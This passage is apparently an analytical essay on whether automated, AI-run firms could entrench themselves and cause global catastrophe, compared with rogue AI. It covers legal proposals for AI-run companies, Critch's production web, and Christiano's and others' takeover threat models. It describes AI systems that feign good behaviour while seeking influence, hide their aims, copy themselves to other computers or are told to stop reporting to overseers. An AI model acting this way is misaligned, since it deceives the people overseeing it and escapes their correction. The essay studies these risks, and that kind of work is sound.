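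Firms hardly ever grow by 20 per cent a year for thirty years, which would make them about 237 times as large. If output per employee stayed the same, a company with 100,000 staff would need nearly 24 million. Long before that, it would run out of customers in its own industry and have to enter others, where established firms know more than it does. The management costs that Coase and Williamson described would also rise, and high profits would attract imitators.

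Automation would have to change several of these things at once. The firm would need workers it could copy, skills that carried over between industries, and management that didn't get worse as the firm grew. It would also need enough chips and electricity to run everything, which would be 237 times as much if each unit of output took the same amount.

The firm would also need to keep this software to itself, or at least use it much better than anyone else. The time it takes to reach half the economy depends on the gap between its growth rate and that of the rest of the economy. If everyone had similar software and the rest of the economy grew by 15 per cent a year, the firm growing by 20 per cent would need about 108 years. Very fast growth across a whole economy is therefore compatible with healthy competition. A firm that grows much faster than everyone else is worrying even if its growth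 rate seems ordinary.

A firm can be entrenched while producing far less than half of an economy's output. A company that produces 1 per cent could be just as hard to remove if everyone else depends on its product and nobody else can make it.

### Owners

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its managers. This works badly when each shareholder owns very little. Suppose an investor with 0.01 per cent of a company could spend £1 million to uncover £1 billion of waste. The investor's share of the saving would be only £100,000, so the investigation isn't worth paying for, even though shareholders as a group would gain far more than it cost.

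Patel expects automation to make supervision by shareholders harder still, which seems likely if nothing else changes. But AI makes investigations cheaper. If software could do the same job for £10,000, even this investor would profit. Software also leaves records that conversations between executives don't, so an automated firm could be easier to inspect than a human one. That depends on whether shareholders have a right to see the records, and whether the records reflect how the software reached its decisions.

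Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that people who use AI agents will often not know the agents' real goals, and that checking every decision would cost more than the agents save. Owners still have the blunt option of withdrawing the firm's money and closing it down, but they are least likely to do so when the firm is making them rich.

Better supervision by owners would not always protect the public, since owners may be happy with a harmful practice that is profitable. It would mainly help with harms that also hurt the owners.

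### Companies without human managers

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. An otherwise fully automated corporation there would still have human directors, though they might approve whatever the software proposed.

Other legal forms are more flexible. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argues that software can control a legal entity through private agreements, without new legislation. For instance, the founders of a limited liability company write most of its internal rules, and they could require the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws that recognise organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm". Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses. As Arbel and colleagues describe his argument, companies run by algorithms would mostly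 be useful for crime, and they might register wherever regulation was weakest.

Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, think courts will need companies run by AI, because otherwise nobody will know whom to sue. A single task may involve dozens of agents from several developers, and many of those agents disappear when the task is finished. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by named people and run by AI systems.

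The owners of an A-corp would register the company and give an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager could then give other agents more limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. Every action would carry a digital signature, so that a court could trace it to the company and then to the owners. Whatever an agent did with the company's permission would count as the company's own act, and the company couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent went too far. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could reach their other assets in cases of fraud or if the company had too little money. The proposal would eventually require registration for any AI agent that takes significant actions in public.

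The law could then influence the agents through the company's assets. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a court that can take those away has leverage over the agent even without knowing its goal. AI safety researchers usually treat this need for resources as a danger, but the proposal relies on it to give the law influence over the agents.

### Whether selection produces firms that courts can govern

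Fines deter a company only if it behaves like one agent, so that the prospect of a fine affects whichever part is about to break the law. Arbel and colleagues expect companies to become like this without anyone designing it, because an AI manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals risks losing everything, and so will grant permissions carefully. Managers who get this wrong will waste their companies' money and run out of computing power. The companies that survive will be those whose parts pursue consistent goals.

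Competitive markets plausibly push automated firms to be coherent and responsive to the law, as human firms face similar pressure. This pressure would also remove the divided motives that make today's firms inefficient and sometimes cautious. A more coherent firm responds better to fines, but it is also better at pursuing its other goals. Selection also requires that firms can fail. An entrenched firm can waste money for years and survive, so competition stops exerting this pressure on the firms that matter most here.

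The threat of losing assets does not always deter a company, even a perfectly rational one. Suppose breaking a rule earns £100 million, the fine is £300 million, and the chance of being caught is 20 per cent. The expected fine is £60 million, so a firm that cares only about money breaks the rule. The fine would have to exceed £500 million to deter it.

If the company has only £50 million, though, a fine can't cost it more than that, so its expected loss is at most £10 million. A court may also hesitate to take the assets of a company that runs half the country's hospitals. The threat therefore works best on companies that have enough to lose but that society can do without.

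In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) accepts that most legal systems could treat AI systems as legal persons but argues that they shouldn't do so now. He worries more about how people would use this status than about the AI itself. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could blame it for an accident, leaving the victim to sue a car that owned nothing. Chesterman would rather strengthen existing law by making software traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security for potential harm.

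The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an A-corp has human owners and Chesterman would allow people to set up companies around AI systems if the limits on liability were transparent. Requiring companies to hold enough money or insurance would fix much of the problem with the company that has only £50 million, but it would not help with the company that is too important to punish.

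The A-corp proposal responds to the worry that such companies will come to own most of the economy by arguing that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps they may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money, or let a company grow only if it had a good record. These remedies all assume that governments can still impose them on very rich companies.

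### Courts

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that the law has centuries of experience with corporations and governments, which, like superintelligent AI, are more capable than any individual. Kolt calls the law's record with them "mixed", and says that even this is diplomatic. One difficulty is that many legal rules were written for human minds. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and courts judge negligence by comparing the accused with a reasonable person. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* case showed how badly such rules can fit a company even when everyone in it is human. If software chose the harmful course and no employee knew, there may be nobody who had a guilty state of mind.

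Kolt also gives reasons to doubt that punishment will control AI agents. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business. People may be unable to switch off a system more capable than they are. And the system's motives may be so unlike those of a person or a company that the threat of punishment has no effect. The last reason is the hardest for supporters of the A-corp proposal to answer. They rely on the claim that almost every goal requires resources, which is probably true of long-term goals. But if an agent has only one short task, what happens to the company afterwards may not affect its goal.

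A firm could also do great harm legally. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people wouldn't notice or even understand. Because using a loophole is legal, courts couldn't punish the firm, and it could continue until legislators discovered the loophole and closed it.

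Automated firms would also use the courts. Kolt describes AI agents as future "consumers" of law that negotiate contracts and sue to enforce them. If software cuts the cost of preparing a lawsuit from £50,000 to £500, a large firm can afford to pursue every dispute and appeal every decision. Cheaper lawsuits would also help its opponents, which could make justice more equal, since at present the richer party can often outspend the other. But with the same number of judges, more lawsuits would mean longer queues, and delay usually benefits an entrenched firm accused of doing harm.

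### Lobbying and dependence

Firms influence the rules they have to follow. Suppose a regulation would cost one company £1 billion and save 100 million people £20 each. The public would gain £2 billion, but few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for £20, while the company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions to stop the regulation. This advantage grows with size. If ten equal firms shared the cost of the rule, each would be tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying, but a single large firm would have no others to rely on.

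AI makes it cheaper for both companies and campaign groups to draft amendments and find legislators who might support them. Campaign groups may gain more from this because they have less money for lawyers. Automated firms would also lose one of the best arguments that companies have in politics. If a carmaker cuts its workforce in a politician's district from 10,000 to 50, it can no longer warn that a new rule will eliminate many jobs there, although it may still pay a large share of the local taxes.

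Kolt sees corporations as a warning about legally recognising a powerful new kind of actor. Legal recognition helped companies become strong enough to shape the law for their own purposes, some of them antisocial, and AI agents with broad legal rights could do the same. They might not need to lobby, because governments are starting to use AI to write laws and regulations. A Brazilian city used it to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated it will do so nationally, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations this way.

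Most government AI systems will probably run on a few underlying models, since the best ones are noticeably better than the rest. Kolt warns that the same biases could then appear in laws and in the judgments that interpret them. The companies behind the models could also direct government agents to enforce some laws and neglect others to suit their business. A supplier could gain from its position even without such blatant interference. If a tax authority would need three years to replace its software, the government can't credibly threaten to cut off the supplier next month. The government can reduce this dependence by keeping a second supplier in use, but this costs more every year and looks wasteful until it needs that supplier.

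A state depends on its citizens' work and taxes, which gives it a reason to side with them against a powerful company. Automation may weaken that reason.

### What governments can still do

A government can correct a problem only if it can find out about it. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks each one acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, although experts in a related survey had rated it among the most severe risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment.

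These figures don't show how careful companies are, because a company may manage a risk without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange. But outsiders have little other evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documents for regulators and notices for users, but it doesn't make companies report the AI risks they face or create.

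Reporting rules can work when they are compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to similar European firms, after they had to start publishing them. The effect is modest, but the rule required only disclosure.

American states have also begun to regulate AI developers before any catastrophe has happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both cover the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This wording describes only the conduct, which avoids the problem of whether the model had a guilty mind. However, the laws apply only to developers of the most advanced models, so an insurer or retailer that automated itself with another company's model could become entrenched without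 being covered by either.

Governments have broken up companies that looked entrenched. In 1911, about five years after the federal government sued Standard Oil, the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up, and it became 34 separate firms. In 1974 the government sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, and the company gave up its local networks in 1984. These cases show that a very large firm with good lawyers can still lose, but they are rare. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year.

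The length of antitrust cases would matter more with automated firms. About nine years passed between the government's lawsuit against AT&T and the company's break-up. In that time, a firm growing by 20 per cent a year becomes about five times as large, and one growing by 40 per cent becomes about twenty times as large. By the time a court order took effect, it would apply to a very different company from the one the government had sued.

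An automated firm would in one respect be easier for a court to split than a company of people, because every new firm could get a copy of the software, whereas experienced staff have to be divided among them. The court could even order the company to give copies to its competitors. But the new firms would then be run by identical systems, which might anticipate each other's decisions well enough to keep prices high without any agreement. The court would have to make sure that the new firms competed, perhaps by requiring them to use different software.

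## How corporate harm could become a global catastrophe

A firm can be entrenched without being catastrophic. A water company that nobody can remove might overcharge its customers slightly for a century and do nothing worse. The fifth premise holds only if firms do damage on a global scale, so the worst things companies have done so far are a good place to start.

### Tobacco, oil and Bengal

The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year and killed about 100 million in the twentieth century. Nicotine is addictive and lung cancer takes decades to appear, so companies could keep customers for most of their lives before the harm became obvious. They also misled people about the danger for decades, as an American federal judge ruled in 2006. Governments collect large sums in tobacco tax, and the Chinese state owns the world's biggest cigarette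 maker. But taxes, health warnings and smoking bans also helped cut the share of American adults who smoke from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in the early 2020s.

Oil companies knew a lot about climate change early on. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, and on average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, close to what happened. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was, though it denies misleading anyone. Candour might not have changed much, since independent scientists were publishing similar forecasts and governments kept subsidising fuel. State-owned companies also produce more than half of the world's oil. Cheap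 solar power and climate policy have slowed the growth of emissions, but emissions still reached a record in 2024.

The East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. When drought ruined the harvests a few years later, the Company did little to feed people and kept collecting taxes. By 1771 it was taking in more than it had before the famine. The traditional estimate is that ten million people died, about a third of the population, though this rests on officials' guesses and some historians put the number far lower. The British state had granted the Company its trading monopoly, and in 1773 it rescued the Company with a £1.4 million loan in return for more control. The Crown took over the Company's territory in 1858, after a rebellion. Bengal had another famine under direct British rule in 1943, in which perhaps three million people died.

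In all three cases, correction took decades and came largely from governments that had earlier profited from the harm. Bengal is the most similar to what people fear from an entrenched firm, because the victims were farmers who had to pay the company taxes, not customers who could at least try to quit, as smokers can.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, uses oil and tobacco to answer people who doubt that an industry could threaten the world. People built the oil industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with their regulators. Critch and Russell think an AI industry could behave the same way, but much faster.

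### What the death tolls assume

In 2023 the *Lancet* published a series on the commercial determinants of health, meaning the ways businesses affect people's health. It attributes at least a third of the world's deaths to four industries: tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and fossil fuels. That would be around 20 million deaths a year.

Estimates like this compare the world as it is with one in which nobody is exposed to the product. If a share p of people smoke, and smokers die at R times the rate of everyone else, then smoking accounts for this share of all deaths:

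p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

If a quarter of people smoke and smokers die at twice the usual rate, the formula attributes 20 per cent of deaths to smoking. Blaming the companies for all of these deaths assumes that nobody would smoke without them, but people grew and smoked tobacco long before there were cigarette companies. If 10 per cent of people would smoke anyway, the companies would be responsible for only 12 per cent of deaths. The same problem is worse for fossil fuels, because without them people would also have lost heating, transport and fertiliser, which save lives.

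Even after a large discount, the total harm from smoking is enormous. It is already a catastrophe in the broad sense, though not an existential one, and it took a whole industry to cause it.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe often use the broad sense of the word too. Saeri and colleagues draw on a survey of 272 experts in which more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. Tobacco kills a million people about every two months, so these forecasts are weak evidence about existential risk.

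### Side effects that grow with output

Firms could cause a global catastrophe most simply by continuing to do what they do now, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a firm's output grows by 20 per cent a year while its pollution per unit of output falls by 5 per cent a year. After 30 years, it pollutes about 51 times as much as it did at the start. If its output had grown by only 3 per cent a year, the same yearly cut in pollution per unit would have roughly halved its total pollution.

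Corporate harm could become a global catastrophe without AI, although automation could supply the growth. It would usually take many firms, because few are large enough to damage the whole planet alone. Customers won't stop the harm if most of it falls on other people, so stopping it depends on governments.

Governments may take decades to notice corporate harm and act on it. American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, although some doctors objected at once. It exposed about half of today's American adults to harmful amounts of lead in childhood. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that people born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Critch and Russell make a similar point about lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could detect it in a single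 meal. Regulators can prevent this by testing food and keeping records.

Automation could make such harms harder to catch in time. Software can help a company design and sell a product faster, but a slow disease takes just as long to develop. If a product reaches a billion people in one year instead of thirty, they will all have used it before the first person falls ill, and doctors won't have had the chance to learn from what happens to the early users.

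The LessWrong commenter who thinks unchecked firms could threaten humanity gives as examples irreparable environmental damage, a health crisis caused by an unnoticed side effect, or a biotechnology that companies released too early. This is a sketch by one person who claims no expertise in biosafety, climate forecasting or corporate governance.

Biotechnology is the most worrying of the three, because a single company's mistake could cause a catastrophe and an infection can keep spreading even if no one else buys the product. Damage to health or the environment would more often leave people alive and able to change course, although some of it, such as the loss of a species, would be permanent. A few competent governments would make a biotechnology disaster much less likely, at least in their own countries, if they tested new organisms before release.

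### The production web

In all of these examples, companies sell things that people want. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described in 2021 how companies might stop needing people at all. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* introduces the "production web", a group of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. It develops as follows:

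1. Companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it run their staff directly.
2. Companies that refuse to automate fall behind, so nearly all of them automate or close.
3. Automated companies can agree deals with each other very quickly, so they prefer to trade among themselves.
4. Companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing become able to supply everything that the group needs.
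5. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and people come to depend on them for their basic needs.
6. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

For a long time this looks like success, because goods get cheaper and workers leave with generous retirement packages. Low prices also make it hard to bring an antitrust case. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to stop. In the version that Critch later published with Russell, the best remaining outcome is a planned shutdown followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. The alternatives are a war against the companies or extinction.

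Critch tells several versions of the story, in which software replaces managers first, or engineers first, or countries relax their rules to attract automated companies. In the fastest version, online organisations run by software go from launch to covering the Earth with factories in about two years. All the versions end the same way, and Critch thinks this is because competition drives the process whoever carries out each step. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and he soon catches up. Similarly, fixing or closing one automated company would only let another take its place.

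Critch may well be right about competition, but the variations don't prove it, since he wrote all the endings. The story also depends on several things going wrong that usually don't.

AI is essential for the fourth step, because today's supply chains would stop within days if nobody came to work. This step also normally requires automation in many firms at once, though one giant firm that owned every stage of production could have the same effect.

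Human demand should restrain companies until quite late. Even a fully automated company has owners who want dividends to spend on houses and holidays. Readers of Critch's essay objected that software that really served these owners would not let drinking water run out without telling them. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as large and opaque networks of parameters, so the readers suspected that his story depended on ordinary AI misalignment. He replied that a board may know its software is imperfect and still tell it to stop checking in, because the meetings slow the company down. Each board would prefer every company to slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so.

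This answer depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose one group of companies reinvests all its income, while a more careful group spends 5 per cent on keeping people safe and fed and reinvests the rest. Suppose also that each group's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests. When the ruthless group has grown 10,000-fold, the careful group has grown about 6,300-fold and is still a major force. If looking after people took half its income, the careful group would have grown only 100-fold and would hardly matter. In a very rich economy, the true cost is probably much closer to 5 per cent than to half. Critch accepts that the cost is small in the long run, but he worries that ruthless companies could gain an advantage early on, and that careful investors would then copy them or buy their shares.

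States are also an obstacle, because they regulate companies over much smaller harms than human extinction and have armies. Critch replies that a country with strict rules would fall behind one with loose rules. That is plausible for taxes and working conditions, but a government has strong reasons to protect its own water supply even if its neighbour doesn't. Oxygen depletion is an unlikely danger, because burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up only a small part of the oxygen in the air. Farmland and water would run short before oxygen did, and people would notice those shortages.

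The production web leads to extinction only if the software is badly misaligned or the major governments all fail to act. A lasting loss of control would only take people depending on the companies and each government deciding, year after year, that shutting them down would cost too much.

### Hitting the wrong target

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, described another way to lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. You can try many messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but no quick test shows whether you have helped him decide if Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

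Machine learning helps most with measurable goals, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Christiano expects society to use it on proxies for what people care about. In his scenario, companies pursue profit, at first mostly by serving their customers and later mostly by manipulating them, controlling regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors still own the shares, but their advisers only make them believe that their money is having an effect. The police learn to reduce complaints, which is easier than reducing crime.

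People can fix this for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. As the system gets more complicated, however, they need software even to find the fixes, and that software relies on proxies of its own. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, since they really are getting richer. Christiano admits that people would legitimately disagree about whether the resulting goals were much worse than those of today's shareholders or corrupt officials.

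Pursuing a proxy harder doesn't always lead to a bad result. Suppose a company tries a number of strategies and keeps the most profitable one. Each strategy's profit is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one from helping customers and the other from fooling them. Customers gain one point for every point of profit from helping them and lose half a point for every point from fooling them. The part from helping has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the average effect on customers.

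| Strategies tried | Effect on customers if the part from fooling them varies equally | Effect if it varies three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | −17 |
| 1,000 | +11 | −36 |

A wider search finds better ways to help people as well as better ways to fool them, so Christiano's story depends on fooling them being much more profitable. Whether it is varies between markets. A café with daily regulars can't gain much from deceiving them, but someone who buys a pension may not discover the problem for thirty years. AI could shift the balance either way, since it makes manipulation easier but can also read the small print for the customer.

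AI matters in this route because it makes searching and persuading much easier. Firms already manipulate people without it, but they can't test a million approaches on each customer. Consumer demand does little to restrain the companies because they are learning to shape what people want. Governments can step in as long as their own measures are reliable, so a lasting loss of control requires the police, regulators and legislators to fail along with the firms. If only the companies failed, the result would look more like the tobacco industry, which did terrible harm but became much easier to control once governments decided to act.

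Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might eventually be unable to reverse such changes because they would have no other options and the system would be powerful enough to stop them.

The essay's second half describes a more sudden catastrophe. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them gain it. After a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them could fail or turn against their users at once, leaving people unable to recover. An automated company might abscond with its money. Such systems would be rogue AI, even if a company had bought them for routine work such as accounting.

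### Many smaller harms at once

A catastrophe could also build up from harms that are each survivable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, where one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger leads to irreversible collapse.

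Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a handful of technology companies control the most capable AI. The richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggle to restore order because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

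One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly but not that it lasts, since the world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020 and more than made up the loss the next year. Connections also let places that are coping help those that aren't. The flash crash of 2010 also spread quickly but didn't last. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes, as Critch and Russell describe, but people stepped in and reversed the damage.

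*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets out a similar argument, in which AI causes several kinds of harm, these harms make each other worse, and together they amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from a fairly ordinary world in which nobody dominates everyone else, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless ambitions. He claims only that this catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, and he deliberately leaves aside ways AI might help.

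Bales's second and most important claim is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies exhaust the institutions that respond to them. Rich people can buy their way out of many problems, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

Suppose a society can deal with 10 units of trouble a year, and four kinds of harm each produce 3 units. That leaves 2 units unsolved after the first year. If each unsolved unit carries over and reduces the next year's capacity by half a unit, the backlog grows to 5 in the second year, about 10 in the third and 16 in the fourth. By the fifth year, the society can deal with less than 2 units. If it had prevented any one of the four harms at the start, it would have faced only 9 units a year and never built up a backlog.

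This kind of collapse can happen without any single enormous harm, but only if society fails to prevent several harms at once. Extra capacity to cope with those harms would also stop it, and governments may get some of that capacity from AI.

AI drives most of the harms in both scenarios, but firms cause only some of them. The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a cyberattack, and when Bales discusses how AI concentrates wealth, he looks at individuals and countries rather than companies. An economy of automated firms could still make both scenarios more likely, by putting people out of work or by running hospitals and power stations on the same few systems. Customers can't do much about this, since they are unlikely to stop buying electricity because the grid has become fragile, so preventing a collapse is mainly a job for governments.

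Most versions of this route would probably end in severe but recoverable harm. Bales describes three ways the harm could become existential. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it, people could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody remains in control, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to resist. His account of losing control cites Christiano as well as Critch and Russell, and it relies on the same pressures to automate and to pursue proxies. The routes overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some of the danger twice.

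## Automated firms compared with rogue AI

An automated firm and a rogue AI could do equally great harm, but usually in different ways and at different speeds. The table compares typical cases, but some rogue systems might act slowly and some automated firms might grow very fast.

| Measure | Automated firm | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually decades | Anywhere from days to decades |
| Warning | Visible harm, but no obvious day on which to act | Possibly none, if the system hides its aims |
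| Who intends the harm | Usually nobody; managers want the profit and tolerate the harm | Possibly the system itself, in pursuit of an aim nobody meant it to have |
| Who can stop it | Competitors, owners, courts and governments | At first, whoever runs the computers; later, perhaps nobody |
| Reversibility | Good at first, then worse as people come to depend on the firm | Good while people can switch the system off, then very poor |
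| Present evidence | Strong for serious harm by firms made of people, weak for a catastrophe caused by automated ones | Good for agents evading limits, weak for a takeover |

A firm normally has to win customers, acquire equipment and outlast its rivals before it can endanger the world. A rogue AI could skip much of this by stealing money or taking over existing computers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, whose 2019 essay described a slow loss of control, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible but unlikely that people will lose control during 2027. These are individual judgements about something that has never happened, so they show little more than how fast informed people think a takeover could be.

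The two dangers also give different kinds of warning. People notice when a firm pollutes a river, even if they take decades to act. A rogue AI that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. A less capable system would probably fail to hide that it was dangerous.

Intent affects which remedies work. A fine can make a harmful product unprofitable, and a firm that only seeks profit will then stop selling it. A rogue AI may have no interest in money or the law, in which case its developer has to retrain it, contain it or switch it off. One successful competitor, lawsuit or government is enough to correct a firm, but if a rogue system has copied itself to other computers, people have to find every copy.

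### People with tools and autonomous agents

Grace thinks it is wrong to compare a superhuman system with unaided people, as arguments about rogue AI often do, because people will have AI tools too. In her example, an AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. If people can always use tools with roughly the same abilities as the agents, the agents may never gain an overwhelming lead in important work. A smaller lead would also reduce the pressure to hand power to agents. People would then lose control more slowly, and might prevent this entirely by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage.

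Grace grants that agents have some advantages:

- There may be no equivalent tool, if training a capable system always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal at every step, while a tool handles only its own part of the work.
- Using an ability of one's own is smoother than using a tool. Someone who can multiply in their head will do it more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator.

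She thinks the last advantage matters mainly for quick, unimportant tasks, since someone choosing a mortgage can easily fetch a calculator. The same applies to firms. If software takes 30 days to plan a factory and a manager spends a day checking the plan, the check adds about 3 per cent to the time. But a price that software sets in one second takes 61 times as long if a manager needs a minute to approve it. A firm could therefore keep people in charge of its biggest decisions with little delay, but very few firms would keep them in charge of every price.

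People also have an advantage in sensitive jobs because employers can't easily verify an AI agent's goals. Grace expects employers to prefer people with tools for these jobs, unless the agent is much better.

A commenter on Grace's essay objects that two AI systems will beat a person working with an AI once AI is better at the person's share of the work. People would then be a "third wheel" when AI systems improve themselves. Something like this happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little from a human partner.

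People can also be too slow even when their judgement is better. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI speeds up combat until commanders can't make informed decisions in time, which pushes them to hand those decisions to AI as well. In one of their stories, military leaders would prefer every country to automate less but don't trust their enemies to hold back. A false alarm then starts a war that is over before anyone understands how it began. A firm that trades shares faces similar pressure, because even a wise decision comes too late if a rival has already bought the shares.

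How soon people become the slow part of the process depends partly on how long agents can work unaided. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying another outlet's report, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

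Models do worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents also look less independent in a company's daily work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November edition shows rapid improvement. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that takes four to eight. Results varied a lot by type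 of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. METR's best-known figures are much higher partly because they require a model to succeed only half the time, but Naam finds a very large gap even when both sides use 80 per cent. Reliability matters a great deal to a firm that wants to remove people. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each of ten consecutive tasks will finish all ten without help only about 11 per cent of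 the time.

So far, the largest measured gains have come from people working with AI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use, also with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff said most of this came from AI helping people rather than working alone. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

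This is roughly what Grace's argument predicts, but people are already struggling to keep up. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November figures, agents there now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is almost 46 hours of work, so a researcher who spent an eight-hour day checking it would have about ten minutes for each hour. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

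Choosing what to work on is one of those tasks. OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind its recent models, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

Grace's argument therefore describes 2026 fairly well. It is less reassuring about later years, because it holds only if people stay better than agents at something important and work fast enough for that to matter. It is also more reassuring about rogue AI than about automated firms, because a company whose directors use excellent AI tools is itself a combination of people and tools. If such combinations can match autonomous agents, the company still has an advantage over everyone with worse tools and less money, even though a rogue AI no longer has one over the company.

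### Whether slow dangers are easier to correct

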